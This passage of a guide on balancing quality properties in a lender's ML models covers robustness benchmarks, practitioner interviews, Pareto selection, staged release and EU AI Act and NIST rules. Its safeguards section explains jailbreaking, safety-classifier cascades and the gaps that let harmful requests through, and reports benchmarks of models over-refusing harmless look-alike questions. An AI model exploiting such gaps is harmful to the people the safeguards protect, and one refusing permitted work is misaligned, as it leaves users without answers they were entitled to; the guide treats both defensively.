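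Such corrections are common enough that *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outsiders to design attacks for particular models. Under further attacks, the robustness figure for one listed defence fell from 71.3% to 64.2%, and another's fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. The lender should therefore have someone who knows how its defence works try to break it before relying on such a figure.

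### Safeguards on language models

Attackers can misuse a language model by phrasing a harmful request so that the model answers it, which is known as jailbreaking. One defence is a classifier that blocks requests and answers that seem dangerous, but it also blocks some harmless requests. For example, a loan officer trying to recognise fake payslips might get a refusal when asking how forgers make them.

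Even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. Out of a million requests:

| | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 5,000 |

The service blocks about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. If the false-alarm rate were 0.05%, the ratio would be about five to one. Whether 50 to one is acceptable depends on the harm. It might be reasonable for requests about biological weapons but absurd for mild insults.

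Checking every request also takes computing time. A cascade can reduce this by running a quick check on every request and a thorough check only on those the quick one flags. Suppose the quick check takes 1% as much computing time as answering a request and flags 5% of harmless requests, and the thorough check takes 20% as much and clears nine out of ten of those. The cascade then wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests and adds 1% + 5% × 20% = 2% to computing time, instead of the 20% added by checking everything thoroughly. But a harmful request gets through if either check misses it. If the quick check catches 98% of harmful requests and the thorough one catches 97% of those it receives, together they catch about 95%.

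Anthropic's experience has followed this pattern. In early 2025 it published *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes separate models trained on synthetic examples based on written rules about what to allow. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it, but it refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computation to run. A revised version still blocked most attacks and hardly increased refusals in ordinary use, though it added noticeably to the computation required. A design from early 2026 sharply reduced that added computation by running a lightweight check on every exchange and sending only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier.

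A service can also reduce the harm from each false alarm by sending flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic's safeguards did with some requests when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If a weaker model can answer 80% of the 5,000 harmless requests in the example well enough, only 1,000 users go without a useful answer. The weaker model needs its own safeguards because some of the requests it receives are harmful. The supplier also has to decide whether the service should fail open or closed when the classifier is down.

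To a lender or other business that builds on such a model, the fallback can look like an unexplained drop in quality. If the supplier doesn't report which model answered, the business may blame its own instructions or data. It should ask for that information and record it with every answer.

Independent researchers measure false refusals with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) showed that some models of the time refused many such questions. *OR-Bench* (2024), a much larger test, found that models that rejected more harmful requests generally rejected more harmless ones too, although some balanced the two better than others.

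Models refuse ordinary users less often than these tests suggest. If a model refuses 10% of the look-alike questions, and such questions make up 1% of normal use, they add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. Their share may be much higher for a fraud team, whose daily work consists of questions about forgery and theft. A lender choosing a model for that team should collect a few hundred of the team's real questions and count how many the model refuses.

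## Choosing a compromise and setting conditions for release

Adding a model, retraining on newer loans or hardening a payslip reader can change several properties of a service at once, so someone has to decide which combination is good enough to release. Interviews with people who build such systems show how they usually decide.

### What practitioners do

*Quality trade-offs in ML-enabled systems* (Indykov, Wohlrab and Strüber, 2025) reports interviews with six people at four Swedish companies that build AI systems for clients. The most common conflict was between saving resources and keeping the system reliable. Three of the four companies also reported a conflict between accuracy and explainability. One company said that clients rarely care how a model works as long as it does its job, and that the company offers simpler models to those who do.

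To balance accuracy against cost, two of the companies settle on an acceptable level of accuracy and then work within their budget. Another rents models from cloud suppliers to save money, and keeps a less accurate model ready in case a supplier fails. One team had put a lot of effort into making a speech-recognition module accurate when the client mainly needed it to be fast.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, interviewed 15 practitioners from 15 companies and then surveyed 50 others. Eleven of the 15 gave correctness the highest rating. But those who run real-time services described latency and cost as fixed limits, and accuracy as the property they adjust. One said more than 30% of users give up on a search that takes over a second.

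Ten of the 15 practitioners gave fairness one of the two lowest ratings. Researchers seem to have different priorities. SE-ML, a project that follows research on machine-learning engineering, describes a review of 206 papers in which fairness and safety were the most discussed qualities and accuracy came seventh. Practitioners cared more about fairness when the law required it. One in finance expected legal action if women received lower credit scores than men with similar histories.

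For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues asked 14 practitioners from 11 companies, most of them German, what explainability conflicts with. Nine named security or privacy, seven accuracy, and six speed or computing resources. One said that if a system for detecting fraudulent car-insurance claims gave detailed reasons for its decisions, fraudsters would learn how to avoid detection.

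Booking.com has a more formal method. Chouliaras and colleagues list 29 qualities of a machine-learning system and 41 engineering practices, such as writing documentation. Thirteen of the company's practitioners scored how much each practice helps each quality. The value of a set of practices is then

coverage = Σ w × min(k, total help from the practices)

where the sum runs over the qualities, w is the importance of a quality and k is a cap. The cap means that extra work on a quality that already has enough support doesn't make up for neglecting another. When the team added practices from published lists, 24 well-chosen practices out of 101 covered 96% of the qualities, as many as all 101 did. However, the lowest possible score is zero. If a data check makes a service more reliable but slower, the method credits the first effect and ignores the second, so it can't identify trade-offs.

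These studies show which conflicts people notice, but not how common or large those conflicts are. The interview samples are small, the researchers found many participants through their own contacts, and nobody measured the systems. Seven of Habiba and colleagues' 14 participants said that explainability reduces accuracy, yet EBMs and LightGBM differed in AUC by at most 0.010 on the two TabArena credit datasets compared above. A team that replaced a black box with a poorly tuned simple model would report a conflict that better tuning might have removed. Agreement in the survey by Wang and colleagues is also weak evidence, because respondents were rating statements that the researchers had already written.

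*Towards systematic trade-off management for MLOps* (Indykov, 2025), a thesis that builds on the Swedish interviews, concludes that efforts to improve one quality usually have side effects on others. It proposes explicit steps for managing these side effects in every phase of the work. A team has to measure the side effects in order to manage them.

### Testing every property at once

If a team measures accuracy on one version of a model and latency on another, it can't be sure that any single version achieves both results. The team should run the old system and every candidate on the same cases and record every property for each.

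The ranking of systems depends on the cases where their results differ. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 language models on 3,076 medical questions. All 12 got the same 47% of the questions right and the same 3.5% wrong, so about half the questions had no effect on the ranking. The labels of disputed cases therefore need particularly careful checking. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the official answer to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 60 of the 445 questions on which the four best models disagreed. Such checks matter more for labels that people assign, such as those on payslips, than for recorded outcomes such as loan defaults.

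A single training run can also mislead. Suppose the lender trains its EBM with the current method and a new one, five times each, changing only the random seed:

| Method | AUC in five runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.787, 0.785, 0.788, 0.786, 0.789 | 0.787 |
| New | 0.790, 0.786, 0.791, 0.788, 0.790 | 0.789 |

The average gain is 0.002, with a 95% interval from about −0.001 to 0.005. If the team had trained each version only once, it could have found anything from a loss of 0.003 to a gain of 0.006. Because the lender retrains every quarter, the average over several runs is a better guide than a single run to what the new method will produce next time. The lender also has to test the particular model it will release.

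The team should repeat the comparison for each important group of applicants. Results for small groups are very uncertain. In a group of 500 borrowers with 20 defaults, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.06. Comparing two models on the same borrowers reduces the noise, but the team could still easily miss a 0.03 drop in AUC. Testing many groups also causes false alarms. If a change affects none of 20 groups, separate tests at the 5% level will still show an effect in at least one group about 64% of the time.

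A rule that allows a release if there is "no significant loss" therefore rewards small tests. It is better to set the largest acceptable loss and require the whole interval to stay within it, which medical statisticians call a non-inferiority test. Suppose the lender will accept a loss of up to 0.005 in AUC:

| Test | Change in AUC (95% interval) | "No significant loss" | "Loss of at most 0.005" |
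|---|---|---|---|
| Few loans | −0.004 (−0.020 to 0.012) | Passes | Fails |
| Many loans | −0.002 (−0.003 to −0.001) | Fails | Passes |

The larger test found a real loss, but the lender can accept it. The smaller test can't rule out a loss four times the limit.

If the team has several candidates, it can also check how much its choice depends on which test cases it used. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of materials research, resampled its problems 10,000 times and ranked five language models on each sample. GPT-6 Astra came first in 97% of them. The lender could resample its loans in the same way, apply its whole selection procedure to each sample, and count how often the same candidate wins.

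### When single-try accuracy hides inconsistency

A language model's accuracy on a single try doesn't show how consistent its answers are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. In every group of variants, these models succeeded at least once in four tries, so they could do the tasks, but not reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

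Each group started from a question that at least one model in an earlier panel had gotten wrong, so failures are probably rarer on ordinary easy tasks. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text. This matters for a lender that uses a model to read photographed payslips.

Two payslip readers that are both 97% accurate on a single try can need different remedies. Suppose reader A always gets the same 97 of 100 payslips right and always misreads the other three, while reader B has a 97% chance of reading any payslip correctly on each try. Over ten tries at each payslip, A is right every time on 97 payslips and B on about 74. Taking the majority of three tries would raise B's accuracy to 99.7% but wouldn't help A. The lender can only tell them apart by running each payslip several times.

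The most accurate model may not be the most consistent. *SO-Arena* (2026) compared 18 models on performance and reliability, which it measured partly by checking whether a model kept its answer when the options appeared in a different order. The two most reliable models ranked sixth and eighth on performance.

### Limits, weights and frontiers

Once the team has its measurements, the simplest way to choose is to set a limit for every property except one, discard the options that break a limit, and pick the remaining option that does best on the last property. The practitioners who treat latency and cost as fixed and then improve accuracy use this method. Limits are easy to check but crude. Under a latency limit of 100 milliseconds, 20 and 99 milliseconds count as equally good, while a model that takes 101 is rejected however accurate it is.

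A weighted sum avoids such sudden cut-offs. The team scores each property, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. With two properties and a weight w between 0 and 1,

total = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × readability

This method can never select some of the options on the Pareto frontier, as three invented options show:

| Option | Accuracy | Readability | Total, w = 0.3 | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 0.7 |
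|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Suppose model A scores 10 for accuracy and 0 for readability, model B scores 4 for both, and model C scores 0 for accuracy and 10 for readability. B is on the frontier because A is less readable and C is less accurate. If accuracy has weight w and readability has weight 1 − w, the weighted totals are 10w for A, 4 for B and 10(1 − w) for C. Either A or C always totals at least 5, so no weight selects B. On a graph of the two scores, B lies below the straight line from A to C. If B scored 6 for both properties, it would lie above the line and have the highest total for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

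Rejecting B is correct if the value of each property is proportional to its score. For example, if each point on either property is worth $10,000, B is worth $80,000 and the others are worth $100,000 each. Rejecting B is a mistake if very low scores do disproportionate harm, as when nobody can explain any refusal. A lender that needs at least 3 on both properties has to choose B. It would find B by setting a minimum score for each property, or by choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best score on any property is smallest. A and C each fall 10 points short on one property, while B falls only 6 short on each.

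A team can also search for the whole frontier before deciding what it wants. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, did this for AUC and three measures of interpretability:

- the share of available features that the model uses
- the share of feature pairs that interact
- the share of features whose effect may change direction, so that a higher value sometimes raises the prediction and sometimes lowers it

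A lender's model with 30 features has 435 possible pairs of features. If debts interact with missed payments, and missed payments interact with time in the job, the second measure also counts debts and time in the job as interacting, for a total of three interacting pairs.

The program keeps a population of 100 candidate designs. Each design groups the features and specifies which ones the model leaves out, which may interact, and which must have a monotonic effect on the prediction. The program repeatedly combines and alters designs, trains boosted trees under each design's restrictions, and keeps the designs that are closest to the frontier and most spread out along it.

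The team tested this on 20 classification tasks, repeating each ten times and giving each method eight hours of computing time. In 40% of runs on average, the search found a model at least as good as tuned XGBoost on all four measures and better on at least one. Compared with EBMs, it did so in 46% of runs. The most accurate models it found had AUCs similar to XGBoost's but used fewer features and interactions.

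The comparison with EBMs overstates the new method's advantage. Schneider and colleagues counted every EBM as using all the features, and every EBM effect as able to change direction, because EBMs could not then enforce a direction during training. In some runs, the EBMs ran out of time and the team had to use default settings. None of the three measures shows whether a loan officer can follow a decision.

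A frontier also rules out fewer options as the number of properties grows. If five candidates' rankings on different properties are unrelated, on average 2.3 of the candidates are on the frontier when there are two properties, and 4.5 when there are five. The lender therefore needs limits or prices as well.

### Choosing between five candidates

Suppose the lender's EBM is due for replacement. Before training anything, the team sets four limits:

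- The 99th percentile of latency is at most 100 milliseconds.
- Loan officers who have studied the model correctly predict at least 80% of its decisions on 400 new applicants, half of whom it refuses.
- At most 2% of decisions are negative flips.
- On loans from a past downturn, the AUC is at most 0.005 below the current model's.

The team keeps the downturn loans out of training for every model, including a copy of the current one. For the last three limits, the whole 95% interval must meet the limit. The team will choose the remaining option with the lowest expected cost. All the figures below are invented.

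| Model | AUC | AUC in downturn | Latency | Officers' correct predictions | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current EBM | 0.783 | 0.770 | 5 ms | 88% | – |
| EBM, ordinary retraining | 0.789 | 0.775 | 5 ms | 88% | 1.8% |
| EBM, trained to break fewer decisions | 0.787 | 0.773 | 5 ms | 88% | 0.8% |
| Boosted trees of depth 2 | 0.788 | 0.774 | 15 ms | 85% | 1.9% |
| EBM distilled from a foundation model | 0.792 | 0.759 | 5 ms | 87% | 1.9% |
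| Boosted trees and neural network | 0.797 | 0.780 | 80 ms | 61% | 1.7% |

Four of the five candidates are on the frontier, so removing dominated options first would eliminate only one. Two candidates fail the limits. The boosted trees paired with a neural network fail because officers can predict only 61% of their decisions. The distilled EBM beats the other EBMs on ordinary loans but fails because its AUC in the downturn is 0.011 below the current model's.

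Of the three remaining options, ordinary retraining beats the depth-2 trees on all five properties. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but the results give the lender no reason to prefer the trees.

The lender now chooses between the two retrained EBMs. If both refuse the same number of applicants, ordinary retraining should prevent about 15 more defaults a year, with an interval from −5 to 35. At $4,000 each, that is worth $60,000. Ordinary retraining also causes 1,000 more negative flips among 100,000 applications. Suppose 200 of these affect existing customers and cost $150 each in complaints and lost business, or $30,000 in total, and the rest go unnoticed. Ordinary retraining is then $30,000 better, so the lender chooses it.

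The team also works out the cost of its limit on predictability. The pair's AUC is 0.008 higher than the chosen EBM's, which might prevent about 50 more defaults and save $200,000 a year. The pair would cost $150,000 a year more than an EBM, so the limit costs the lender about $50,000 a year. Managers may decide that this is too much to pay for decisions that officers can follow, though they couldn't drop the limit if the law required it.

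The written record should include the limits and the date the team set them, the results for all five candidates, the assumed costs, and the name of the person who approved the choice. It should also state what would change the decision. In this case, the other EBM would be better if a negative flip cost more than $300 per existing customer. Without this record, the next person to propose the pair would have to repeat the exercise.

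### Release conditions

These tests all use past loans, so the lender releases the new EBM gradually. Practitioners interviewed by Wang and colleagues often start with under 5% of users and return to the old model immediately if business results get worse. The lender's plan might look like this:

| Stage | Share of applicants the new model decides | Length | Return to the old model if |
|---|---|---|---|
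| Shadow | None, but it scores everyone | 2 weeks | Scores don't match a rerun on the same data |
| Trial | 5% | 4 weeks | Latency exceeds 100 ms, or the approval rate is 5 points from the expected rate |
| Partial release | 25% | 8 weeks | Missed first payments are 1 point above the old model's |
| Full release | 100% | Until the review | Calibration, or results for a group, break a limit |

The number of applicants determines what each stage can detect. At 100,000 applications a year, the trial covers about 400. If the expected approval rate is 90%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the trial can reveal a serious fault but not a small change.

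Suppose that in the partial release, the new model approves 3,400 loans and the old one 10,200, and normally 5% of borrowers miss the first payment. If the models are equally good, the new model's rate will exceed the old one's by at least one percentage point in about 1% of such releases. If the new model's true rate is 7%, the trigger has about a 98% chance of being met. Comparing the models over the same weeks matters because a recession would raise missed payments under both. Both probabilities assume a single check at the end of the eight weeks. If the team applied the same trigger every week to the loans made so far, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 27%, mainly because the first checks would cover so few loans. The team should therefore decide in advance when to check, and require a larger gap at any early check.

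The lender should assign applicants to models at random, but a person who applies again should get the same model. Otherwise, people could reapply until they reach the more lenient one.

Returning to the old model doesn't cancel loans the lender already made. If the new model raised the default rate by 2 percentage points, the partial release would lead to 68 extra defaults, costing $272,000. A full release over the same eight weeks would cost about $1.1 million. The old model also has to remain usable, with its data feeds running and its software compatible, until the new one passes every stage.

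Full default results arrive a year after the last loans in the partial release, so the lender sets a review for that date, or earlier if the mix of applicants changes noticeably. The model stays in use only if someone approves it again at the review.

### Common failures

Teams often set thresholds after seeing the results. Suppose someone at the lender notices the distilled EBM's high AUC and suggests relaxing the downturn limit from 0.005 to 0.015. There may be good reasons for the change, but the team would be choosing a limit to fit a model it already likes. For any such change, the lender can require a second person's approval and a new test on loans nobody has used yet.

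According to SE-ML, several lines of research conclude that single scores obscure important failures. Suppose the lender scores each property from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best, then combines them by giving AUC half the weight and dividing the rest equally among the other properties. The pair of boosted trees and a neural network gets 0.65, compared with 0.46 for the EBM the lender chose. The higher score hides the fact that loan officers can't predict what the pair will do. If managers want a single number, the team should show the separate results next to it.

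Small permitted losses can also add up. If each quarterly release may lose 0.005 in AUC compared with the one before, the lender could lose 0.02 in a year without breaking the rule. It should compare each new model with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. The reference can be an old model that the team tests on current loans, so that changes in the economy affect both models.

A limit on an easily measured proxy can also defeat its purpose. If the lender allows at most 15 features, a team can meet the limit by merging several plain features into one obscure index, which makes decisions harder to follow. The test with loan officers would reveal the problem.

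### The EU AI Act and the NIST framework

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, including credit models, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must maintain that level throughout the system's life, and the instructions they supply must state the accuracy levels and the accuracy metrics used. The article also covers resilience to faults, which backups may help provide, and protection against attacks such as altered inputs and planted training data. A lender that builds a credit model for its own use counts as a provider.

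Article 15 doesn't explain how to balance these properties. Article 9 requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact and to find an appropriate balance when meeting them. It also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, so they can't choose thresholds to fit the results. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe any trade-offs providers made in meeting the requirements.

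The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, which will now apply to credit models from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including reliability, security and resilience, explainability, privacy and fairness. It warns that addressing each one separately doesn't make a system trustworthy, and gives accuracy versus interpretability as an example of a trade-off. NIST provides no weights or thresholds because the right balance depends on the setting. It asks organisations to document how much risk they will tolerate, decide explicitly whether to deploy a system, and have a way to switch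 it off.

In July 2025, the U.S. government's AI Action Plan called on NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A lender that bases its release conditions on the framework should record which version it used.
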